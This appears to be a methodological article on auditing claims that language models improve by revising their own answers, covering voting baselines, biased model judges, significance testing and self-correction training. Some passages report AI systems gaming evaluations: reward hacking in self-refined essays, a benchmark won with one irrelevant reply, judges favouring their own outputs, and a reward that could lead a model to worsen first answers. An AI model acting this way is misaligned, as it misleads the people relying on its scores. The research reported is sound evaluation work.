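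Mathematics also suits voting unusually well. For summaries or essays, the alternatives to self-criticism are to pick a draft at random or have a judge choose one, and self-criticism may well beat both. Mirzaei makes this point in defence of Self-Refine, which its designers intended largely for open-ended writing. Such a test should still give both methods the same number of calls. If revision takes seven calls, it should be compared with the best of about six drafts, with one call left for the judge.

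### Questions on which the majority is wrong

Voting also fails when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Wang and colleagues found that adding samples lowered accuracy on questions where the right answer was not the model's most common answer.

Reasoning models may be especially likely to repeat their mistakes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. The share of identical pairs was higher with reasoning on in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the 32B model on MATH-500, it rose from 30% to 49%.

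Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half the attempts were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500, where voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether reasoning was on or off.

A vote is therefore a strong baseline, but other methods could do better with the same number of tokens. Althoubi tested seven schemes that give more weight to answers in which the model is more confident, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None reliably beat a plain vote, so an auditor can use the plain vote without weakening the baseline.

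Revision could help on the questions where voting fails, but these are difficult to correct. A model that keeps reaching the same wrong answer is likely to judge it correct on review too, as GPT-OSS-20B did with the problem about three positive numbers.

### Mixing revision with fresh attempts

A system can combine revision with new attempts. Adaptive Replay Refinement begins with four independent answers and has the model revise each one. When a revision reproduces its input word for word, further rounds of the same deterministic procedure would return the same answer, so the system keeps that answer as a vote and uses the compute this saves for a new attempt.

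Bilal and colleagues compared this with plain voting at an equal number of arithmetic operations, counting the text the model read as well as what it wrote. At the largest compute budget, the two were level on three of five sets of mathematics problems, and voting led by up to 7.3 points on the other two. Most of the method's improvement over its four first answers came from new attempts, which added 3.0 to 6.0 points, while revising the original four added at most 2.5.

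For each model and benchmark, Bilal and colleagues subtracted the number of answers that revision broke from the number it repaired, and divided by the number of revisions. The most useful finding for an auditor is that the mixed method beat voting by 1.3 points on average where this net repair was above 0.25%, but lost by 8.7 points where it was negative. On LiveBench reasoning tasks, voting was better for all five models tested, by as much as 20.4 points. The mixed method's largest wins, of 7.0 to 14.5 points with a Gemma model, came from formatting, because only 37 to 41% of that model's first answers put the result where the scoring software could read it.

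Another approach keeps the first part of a failed solution and rewrites the rest. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) present UPTURN, which uses one small trained classifier to flag solutions that are probably wrong and another to choose where to cut them. The model then gets the part before the cut, followed by the instruction "Resolve this concisely." UPTURN's average accuracy across four models and six mathematics benchmarks was 55.3% with 16 solutions and up to 16 corrections per question, compared with 37.1% for 32 fresh solutions.

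These figures are the average accuracy of individual solutions, so they don't show an 18-point advantage over voting. The extra 16 attempts gave the baseline more varied answers to choose from, but they didn't raise its score, because drawing more fresh solutions doesn't raise an average. Jeon and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, in which the classifier that flags errors picks one solution per question. UPTURN leads that comparison by 63.0% to 52.0%.

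That lead is still substantial and suggests that a partly correct solution can be worth keeping. But a tight length limit cut off many of the baseline's solutions, which gives an advantage to any prompt that asks the model to be concise. When the researchers doubled the limit, UPTURN's lead over the best rival correction method shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9. The next step would be to compare UPTURN with a majority vote under the longer limit.

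### When revision should win

Suppose a reliable checker has rejected a draft. A fresh attempt costs c₁ tokens and succeeds with probability s, while a revision costs c₂ tokens and succeeds with probability r. The next tokens are better spent on revision if

$$\frac{r}{c_2} > \frac{s}{c_1}$$

If a fresh program takes 2,000 tokens and works 2% of the time, a revision that rewrites a single function for 500 tokens needs only a 0.5% chance of success to match it per token. A revision that writes a critique and then the whole program again, for 3,000 tokens, needs 3%. Revision should therefore do best on long outputs with small, local faults, if the system can edit the faulty part without regenerating the rest.

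The success rate s should be measured on questions where earlier attempts have failed, where it is lower than the average over all questions. This may be one reason repair does relatively well on hard problems. On the competition-level tasks in APPS, GPT-3.5 succeeded up to 34% more often with repair than with fresh programs alone, although it gained very little on the benchmark as a whole. Difficulty also lowers r, and Olausson and colleagues found it hard to predict whether r or s would fall further.

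Specific feedback can raise r without changing s. In experiments by Stechly and colleagues, revision did better than fresh attempts on Blocksworld when the feedback named the first error, but it did not on graph colouring.

Without a reliable checker, the inequality no longer applies, because revision can also break right answers and the system has no reliable signal for when to stop. Revision then beats repeated sampling only if its net repair rate is positive and large enough to exceed the gain from using the same tokens for more votes.

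## Use a judge that did not guide the revision

A program can check sums and run tests on code, but judging whether a revised essay, conversation or refusal is better than the first draft takes a person or a language model. Researchers often use a model because people are slow and expensive, and in many revision loops the same model writes the text, criticises it and scores the result. A higher score may then mean only that the text has become more like what that model rates highly.

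### How a score can rise while quality stays the same

A judge's score is the true quality of a text plus the judge's error. A loop that keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the current version will favour both good texts and overrated ones. Suppose a model writes ten revisions that are all as good as the first draft, and the judge's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest-scoring of the eleven versions will score about 1.6 points above its true quality.

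If the judge's errors are random, scoring the winner again removes the inflation. But if a judge consistently overrates something, such as elaborate vocabulary, rescoring may repeat the mistake. Buvanesh and colleagues found a similar problem when models ranked their own solutions. Written feedback makes this worse because it shows the author model what the judge scores highly. Detecting this kind of inflation requires a judge with different errors.

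In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of selection by having models pick the best of their own Yoruba-to-English translations. On a 25-point scale, Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.75 points on average, but overrated its favourite out of 32 by 20.9. Two other models showed smaller increases.

A judge's score can differ greatly from a reply's quality when the reply is designed to cheat. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reached a win rate of 86.5% on a popular model-judged benchmark by giving the same irrelevant reply to every question.

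### Essays that improved only in the judge's scores

Reward hacking means raising a score that stands in for what people want without giving them more of it. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 human-written college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay out of ten and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4.

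Human raters with a background in the humanities scored the same essays using the same rubric. Three people rated each version, in shuffled order, and no rater saw two versions from the same run.

The GPT-3.5 judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the judge's scores were much higher than the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's did not. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human scores either stopped rising after one round or later fell.

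Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model. But in one of their own controls, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the conversation or influenced the revisions gave scores close to the human ones. This copy had the same weights as the judge, so shared weights alone can't account for the gap.

The gap evidently depended on how much of the earlier conversation the author and judge could see. It appeared when both saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although a smaller one could have been missed with 23 essays per condition. So in this experiment, scoring the final essays in a new conversation would have removed most of the inflation. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human scores for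 its essays rose in the later rounds.

### Bias that grew over ten rounds

Starting a fresh conversation does not always stop a model from overrating its own work. In the main experiment by Xu and colleagues, six models translated text from four languages into English and revised their translations over several rounds. The models saw only their latest draft or the latest feedback, yet they overrated their work more as the rounds went on. The loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. This rule favors overrated drafts, so the bias could have grown even if the models' judgement did not get worse.

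To check the automatic quality scores, one graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds. By these ratings, GPT-4's average overestimate of its own translations' quality grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations had not measurably improved. Ratings from one person are weak evidence, but they were consistent with the automatic scores.

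One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 first translated this as "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Two revisions changed "without diabetes" to "non-diabetic" and "added" to "elaborated". GPT-4 raised its score for the translation from −11 to a perfect zero, while the human score stayed at −11.

Automatic measures of fluency and understandability did rise over the rounds, so the models may have been responding to a real improvement, though not in the accuracy the task required.

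Xu and colleagues also asked three models to paraphrase 100 translations from a different system without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini scored the original translations below their measured quality. Paraphrasing lowered the measured quality, but all three models' scores rose relative to it. Rewriting a text in a model's own style can therefore be enough to make that model score it more generously. However, the quality measure compares each translation with a reference, so it may have given lower scores to some paraphrases that were as good as the originals.

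### Whether newer judges favour their own answers

Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions that doctors had asked about patient care. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers with authorship hidden. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Both ranks are for the same text, so writing better answers does not by itself create a gap between them.

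All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The table covers five of them, with average ranks worked out from the published win rates and overall rankings.

| Model | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other seven | Reported bias, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
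| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The moderate figure for Claude Opus 5 is close to the maximum possible, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. The result for GPT-5.6 Terra depends heavily on the measure. It scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them more than two places higher.

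Hiding the authors' names did little to reduce the bias. It fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when Ansari and colleagues revealed the names. Removing the scoring criteria also made almost no difference.

The other models' average can be wrong, though. For example, a model might both write answers with more citations and score such answers higher, and those answers could in fact be better. The planned review by physicians would help to settle this, but it is still incomplete.

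Judges can favor their own outputs even when clear criteria leave less room for differences in taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models check requirements that a program can verify, such as "no commas" or passing a particular test. They counted how often each judge passed an output that had failed. On the programming tasks, most judges made this mistake significantly more often with their own outputs than with those of unrelated models. GPT-5 made it 20 times as often, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. On the simpler writing instructions, the difference was significant for only two judges. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias moved scores by up to ten points, but several judges were stricter with their own answers.

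### How much of this is really self-preference

A model judging answers may prefer its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, not because it wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, authorship does not explain its mistake.

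Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. Some self-preference remained, particularly in larger models. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers 19 points more than other models'. Most of these models are older than the ones Ansari and colleagues tested, so the 10.4% figure may not apply to the newer ones.

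Self-preference has persisted into 2026, but its size depends heavily on the judge, the task and the control. The explanation that Roytburg and colleagues favour implies that a model judges badly on the same questions it answers badly, so it gives no reason to trust a self-scoring loop. An outside judge that is weak at the task would have the same problem, so an audit needs a judge that is both independent and good at the task.

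These studies also compare answers by different models, whereas an audit of self-correction usually compares two drafts by the same model. If that model is also the judge, a general bias toward its own writing would raise both scores and largely cancel out. The bias becomes a problem if revision makes the text more typical of the model, which is most likely when a person or another system wrote the first draft, as with the college essays. It also matters when a paper compares a self-revising model with other models.

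### Following an instruction and noticing harm

In research on harmful replies, "moral self-correction" often means something other than revision. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic models on questions designed to reveal stereotypes. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi through an app, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include that information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell.

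The researchers compared the plain question with a version that added "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." In a third version, the model also reasoned about how to avoid bias before answering. For the largest model, the added sentence reduced a measure of stereotyped answers by about 43%, and the sentence plus reasoning reduced it by about 84%.

The model never saw or revised a first answer. The experiment shows that a large model can act on a general request to be fair without a definition of fairness, but it doesn't test whether the model notices bias in its own writing.

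Two other experiments fit this reading. When filling in pronouns for people in various jobs, the largest model could either match employment statistics or avoid gendered pronouns, depending on the instruction. In a test about admitting students to a law class, it was three points less likely to recommend a Black applicant than an otherwise identical white one. With the instruction and reasoning, it became seven points more likely to recommend the Black applicant, whereas a model that had measured and removed its own bias would have shown a gap near zero.

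Later studies examine whether such changes are superficial. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B revise toxic text over several rounds, this time with its earlier replies visible. The model tended to add harmless sentences and leave the toxic phrase in place. In one case, a news item quoted a goalkeeper calling her opponents "a bunch of cowards", and the revision kept the quotation but added that she had apologised. An automatic toxicity score may fall when harmless text surrounds an insult, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the model removed anything. This example of failure is debatable, though, because keeping an accurate quotation may be the right choice.

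In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, a related team (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) showed Mistral 7B two of its own replies from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. The model chose correctly less often than it had succeeded in making replies less toxic. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because some pairs may have been almost equally toxic.

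Stereotype questions allow a closer match. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined cases in which small models had avoided a stereotype when instructed to. Asked about the stereotype in a separate yes-or-no question, the models identified it in only 63% to 67% of those cases, so they evidently had not needed to recognise it to give the approved answer. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

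To separate the two abilities, an auditor can give a model a mixture of its own harmful and harmless replies, with a neutral prompt that doesn't name any harm, and count how many of each it flags. The other test puts the ethical principle in the first prompt, which the Constitutional AI comparison did not do. If the instruction alone explains the gain, it may be enough for known harms, but a safeguard against harms that nobody listed depends on the model detecting them.

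### Setting up a fair comparison

The final judge should play no part in writing, giving feedback, choosing drafts or tuning prompts. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving a whole model family for evaluation, but warns that models trained on overlapping data may still share a bias. A panel also helps, as Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without removing it.

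Blinding should hide the model's name, which text came first, and how many rounds produced it. The auditor therefore has to shuffle the versions and delete phrases such as "here is the improved draft". If the judge compares two texts side by side, the auditor should present each pair in both orders, because judges can favour a text for its position.

The audit should also control for answer length. In the medical study, answers twice as long ranked about 1.3 places better, even after controlling for who wrote them. If revisions are longer than first drafts, the auditor should request first drafts of the same length as the revisions and compare the two.

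Another baseline is a plain rewrite, in which the same model rewrites its draft for as many rounds as in the revision, but without criticism or a request to improve it. If the judge rates the rewrites as highly as the revisions, the critique has added nothing that the judge can detect.

People should then rate a sample of both first drafts and revisions under the same blinding. The judge has to agree with the raters on the drafts and on the revisions separately. The GPT-3.5 judge in the essay experiment agreed with people about the original essays, so it would have passed a check on those alone.

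### What human ratings can miss

Human raters may also reward fluent prose and overlook mistakes that take expertise or time to find. A reader without the Yoruba source or a reference translation could easily prefer the smoother sentence about the rats. Raters need clinical knowledge to judge medical answers, and they need sources and enough time to check factual claims.

Some faults are also visible only across many replies. A rater who reads one essay at a time can't tell that revision has made all the essays sound alike. Someone who reads a single admissions recommendation can't tell that the model would have answered differently for an applicant of another race. To detect that kind of bias, evaluators need to test many pairs of applications that differ only in race and count how often the recommendation changes.

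## Check that the gain exceeds chance variation

A gain from revision can pass every check so far and still be due to chance. One source of chance is the selection of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, so another draw would have been somewhat easier or harder. Chance also affects the answers, because a model that samples its output can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

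Rerunning a test shows only how much a model's answers vary between runs, not how much its score depends on the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. If each model always repeats its answers, a rerun gives the same scores. But with a different 100 questions, each score would typically change by about five, so the lead of two means very little.

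Miller's formula for the variance of a score on n questions keeps the two kinds apart:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here x is the model's chance of getting a given question right, and σ² is the variance of repeated answers to that question. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. If x is spread evenly between zero and one, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Averaging two answers per question then removes a third of the variance, and averaging four removes half. No number of answers removes more than two thirds, and only adding questions reduces the rest.

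Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the second term, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make the first term larger. It also doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. When Sethi tried six methods on 60 arithmetic problems with a DeepSeek model, every gain came from the same problem, which was also the only one where identical requests at temperature zero had returned different answers.

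### Compare the answers question by question

Accuracy before and after revision is measured on the same questions, so the analysis should pair the results by question. In the GPT-4 run by Huang and colleagues, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. Treating these as results from two unrelated sets of questions gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the difference, but it ignores how many individual answers changed. Only the questions whose answers changed between right and wrong help show whether revision helps or harms.

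McNemar's test uses only those. If revision makes no difference on balance, each changed outcome is equally likely to be a breakage or a repair, like a coin toss. With b broken answers and c repaired ones, the exact two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if only chance were at work. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Suppose revision broke ten answers and repaired two. If each change were equally likely to be a break or a repair, the twelve changes would have 4,096 equally likely sequences, of which 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 contain two repairs or fewer. Doubling 79/4,096 to include equally lopsided splits in the other direction gives p = 0.039.

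The same net loss of eight can come from other splits:

| Broken | Repaired | Exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 17 | 9 | 0.17 |

These rows span the full range of possibilities for the GPT-4 run, which started with nine wrong answers. The loss after one round is significant only if revision corrected at most two of them. The unpaired analysis gives a p-value of about 0.10 in every case, which can be too high or too low.

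Critics' results need this test too, but the tables of Huang and colleagues give accuracies without it. Some of the losses they report are significant regardless of how many answers revision corrected and how many it spoiled. GPT-4 had 13 fewer correct answers on GSM8K after the second round, which gives a p-value of at most 0.03. Llama 2's fall from 62.0% to 43.5% on 200 GSM8K questions is also significant. But GPT-4's first-round loss of five questions out of 200 on CommonSenseQA could not be significant. Even if revision corrected no wrong answers, five changes in the same direction have a p-value of 0.06.

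*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports the counts needed for this calculation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems once and got 52 right, and different reviewers then criticised those solutions. When the model reviewed its own work, it repaired nine answers and broke three, a gain of six points with p = 0.146. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, it repaired 12 and broke none, a gain of 12 points with p = 0.0005. Both conditions changed 12 outcomes, so the p-values differ only because of how those changes split between repairs and breaks.

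The gain from the outside reviewer was significant and the gain from self-review wasn't, but this doesn't show that the outside reviewer was better. Tanveer's direct test of the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.238).

### Repeat the run with different seeds

A random seed determines which outputs a model samples. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each on mathematics benchmarks. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, scores varied by up to 15 percentage points between seeds. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few lucky answers can look like a large improvement.

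Settings that papers often don't report also changed the scores. Changing the temperature shifted average accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters shifted it by up to eight points on AIME'24, and one model scored 22.2% with one evaluation package and 17.7% with another. If initial responses and revisions are run on different set-ups, their scores could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the critique.

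Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores and standard deviations over ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH-500. The other models were all trained from the one in the top row.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
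| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, including AIME. In the retest, none of the three models was significantly better than the starting model. DeepScaleR's gain held up, both in the retest and on the following year's AIME.

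These results come from trained models, but the advice to use at least ten seeds on small benchmarks and report the spread applies equally to revision. The spread in the table covers only variation between runs. Ten runs on 30 problems still test only 30 problems, and Miller warns against treating them as 300 independent results. The right method is to average the scores for each question and then calculate the standard error across questions. Mirzaei's intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between runs.

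Related questions need similar care. If a benchmark includes the same problem in ten languages, a model that fails it in one language will probably fail it in others. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

Pairing and repetition work best together. Wang estimates that if two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this threshold to about eight points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between two and four.

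### The best of several variants

Researchers usually try more than one revision prompt. Suppose a team tests five prompts that have no real effect, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard error of 2.5 points, about typical for Mirzaei's comparisons on 150 questions. The expected maximum of five draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.16, so the best prompt will show a gain of 1.16 × 2.5 = 2.9 points on average. The same bias arises when researchers choose the best of five rounds after seeing the scores, or, in the opposite direction, when a critic reports the worst of five prompts.

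| Useless variants tried | Expected gain of the best | Chance that at least one looks significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.4 points | 5% |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 12% |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 22% |
| 20 | 4.7 points | 40% |

In practice, the variants are seldom independent. If five prompts revise the same first answers, a lucky or unlucky set of first answers affects all five gains alike, and this shared error doesn't influence which prompt wins. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found that when Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, between 44% and 60% of the error variance was specific to each rewrite, which would reduce the 2.9 points to about two.

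Small question sets make the inflation much worse. In a pre-registered study, Hu and Tang repeatedly kept whichever instruction scored best on the same questions. With 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on questions not used to choose it. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. McNemar's test on the winner doesn't correct for this, because the test's error rate holds only for a variant chosen before anyone saw the results.

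### Separate choosing from testing

The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt and the number of rounds on development questions, then score that one choice on questions nobody has used. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that the development score shows which candidate looked best on a particular sample, while a user needs to know how well the whole process of tuning and deploying would do on fresh tasks.

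Testing on fresh questions removes the bias but not the chance variation. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions gave the right gain on average, though a single estimate was off by about six points. If a team holds back only a handful of questions, its estimate will be unbiased but too imprecise to use.

The analysis also needs to be planned in advance, because small choices can change whether a gain counts as statistically significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The approximate version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049, and the exact version gives 0.054. Using a one-sided test, which looks only for gains, makes a larger difference. With 11 repairs and three breakages, the p-value is 0.057 for a two-sided test and 0.029 for a one-sided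 test. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on training models to revise, uses a one-sided test. The two-sided test is the safer default because revision often lowers accuracy.

A paper that tests several variants should correct for the number of tests. Holm's method sorts the p-values and requires the smallest of m to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) applies it to 48 comparisons of how often models correct an error when the label on the earlier text changes, and 28 remained significant. One of the largest effects was a 53-point rise from a baseline of 16.7% on 30 mathematics tasks. Five further runs of the baseline averaged 16.0%, so an unlucky baseline can't explain a gain of that size.

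### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The usual target is 80%. For a paired comparison in which revision changes the correctness of a share d of the answers and has a true net effect of δ, the formulas of Miller and Kotawala reduce to

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a three-point gain takes about 860 questions if 10% of outcomes change, and about 1,740 if 20% do. Miller's example, which uses different assumptions, requires 969. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

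Many self-correction experiments are far smaller. If self-correction changes the outcome on 10% of 200 questions, a true gain or loss of four points would reach significance only about 40% of the time, so "no significant improvement" in a run of this size is weak evidence against a method.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. The exact test needs at least six changes in one direction to reach p < 0.05, and on 200 questions six changes amount to three percentage points. If the true effect is two points, every significant estimate in the right direction will overstate it by at least half.

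A strong first attempt leaves even less room to detect a gain. In Sethi's experiment, the DeepSeek model got only four of 60 arithmetic problems wrong, so even a method that repaired all four and broke nothing would not have produced a significant gain (p = 0.125). The GPT-4 run on GSM8K was nearly as constrained. To reach significance, revision would have had to repair at least six of the nine errors without breaking any of the 191 right answers. The run had far more room to show harm than benefit. An auditor can spot this limit before any revision by counting the initial errors.

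A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of "not significant". For self-review in Tanveer's experiment, the 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to +13 points, so the data are consistent with both a slight loss and a gain as large as the outside reviewer's. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) attributes 4.5 points of one system's gain on graduate-level science questions to the content of the first draft, but this estimate is also uncertain. It is based on 16 changes for the better and seven for the worse (p = 0.095). An 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size would require about 430 questions, and this study had about 200.

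Researchers can claim that revision has no useful effect only if the confidence interval for the change in accuracy excludes any gain large enough to matter. If revision changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of questions, a 95% interval extending one percentage point either side of zero requires about 3,800 questions, nearly three times as many as the GSM8K test set contains.

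## Test models trained to correct themselves

Training can add to a model's behaviour, while a review prompt can only draw on behaviour the model already has. Developers know the correct answers to their training questions, so they can directly reward the model for fixing wrong answers and penalise it for changing right answers to wrong ones. Using correct answers this way is legitimate if the test questions are new and the finished model runs without access to the correct answers.

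However, training usually improves the first answer too, so a comparison with the untrained model doesn't isolate the effect of revision. A better control is a second copy of the starting model that gets the same questions and training compute but is rewarded only for its first answer. Researchers should report first-attempt accuracy and the change from revision separately for both copies. If the self-correcting model's final answers are no better than the control's first answers, the revision step has only added computation.

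### SCoRe and its two training stages

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a method developed at Google DeepMind. The researchers began with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt mathematics problems twice, telling it between attempts that there might be an error. They then trained it on selected pairs of attempts and tested it on 500 new problems.

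| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the first answer only | 61.8% | 59.4% | Not given | Not given |
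| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all questions. Training only on successful corrections made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones than before. When the paired version added examples of right answers that stayed right, revision no longer corrected wrong answers or spoiled right ones. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". Leaving every answer unchanged is a safe way to imitate such data, since it matches all the examples in which the first answer was right.

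Imitation had another weakness. The examples contained mistakes the model made before training, but its mistakes changed as it learned. During training, it got better at correcting the first attempts in the examples but worse at correcting its own.

Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch, because the model makes fresh attempts throughout training and earns rewards for correct ones. But it can still collapse, because a model can earn full reward on the training questions either by learning to fix bad first answers or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, accuracy rose on both attempts but the gap between them didn't grow.

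SCoRe therefore splits the training in two. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. This teaches the model to treat the two attempts differently. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, with a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, the total before penalties is

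$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

With α = 2, two right answers score 2, a repair scores 3 and a breakage scores −1. The bonus discourages collapse, but when α is above one, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, a repair scores higher than two right answers. In principle, a model could raise its reward by making its first answers worse, which is a strong reason to report first-attempt accuracy. SCoRe's first-attempt accuracy was 1.8 points below the answer-only model's on mathematics and 1.3 points below the untrained model's on the HumanEval programming problems. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, so there is no clear sign that SCoRe made first answers worse.

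### How much of SCoRe's gain came from revision

The paper's headline figure is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on mathematics, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. SCoRe achieved 14.4 of those points by teaching the model to change fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 by teaching it to correct more wrong answers.

The 4.4-point gain is unlikely to be luck. Revision corrected about 29 wrong answers and made seven right ones wrong, which gives p = 0.0003 on the exact McNemar test. But the model trained only on first answers reached 61.8%. SCoRe's final answers scored 11.8 points higher than the untrained model's first answers, and answer-only training would have supplied 9.2 of those points. Training for revision added the other 2.6 points, or 13 questions, and required a second attempt on every question.

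On HumanEval, revision raised SCoRe's accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, a gain also well beyond chance. Kumar and colleagues used the answer-only control just for mathematics, so it is unclear how much of this larger gain would remain under that control.

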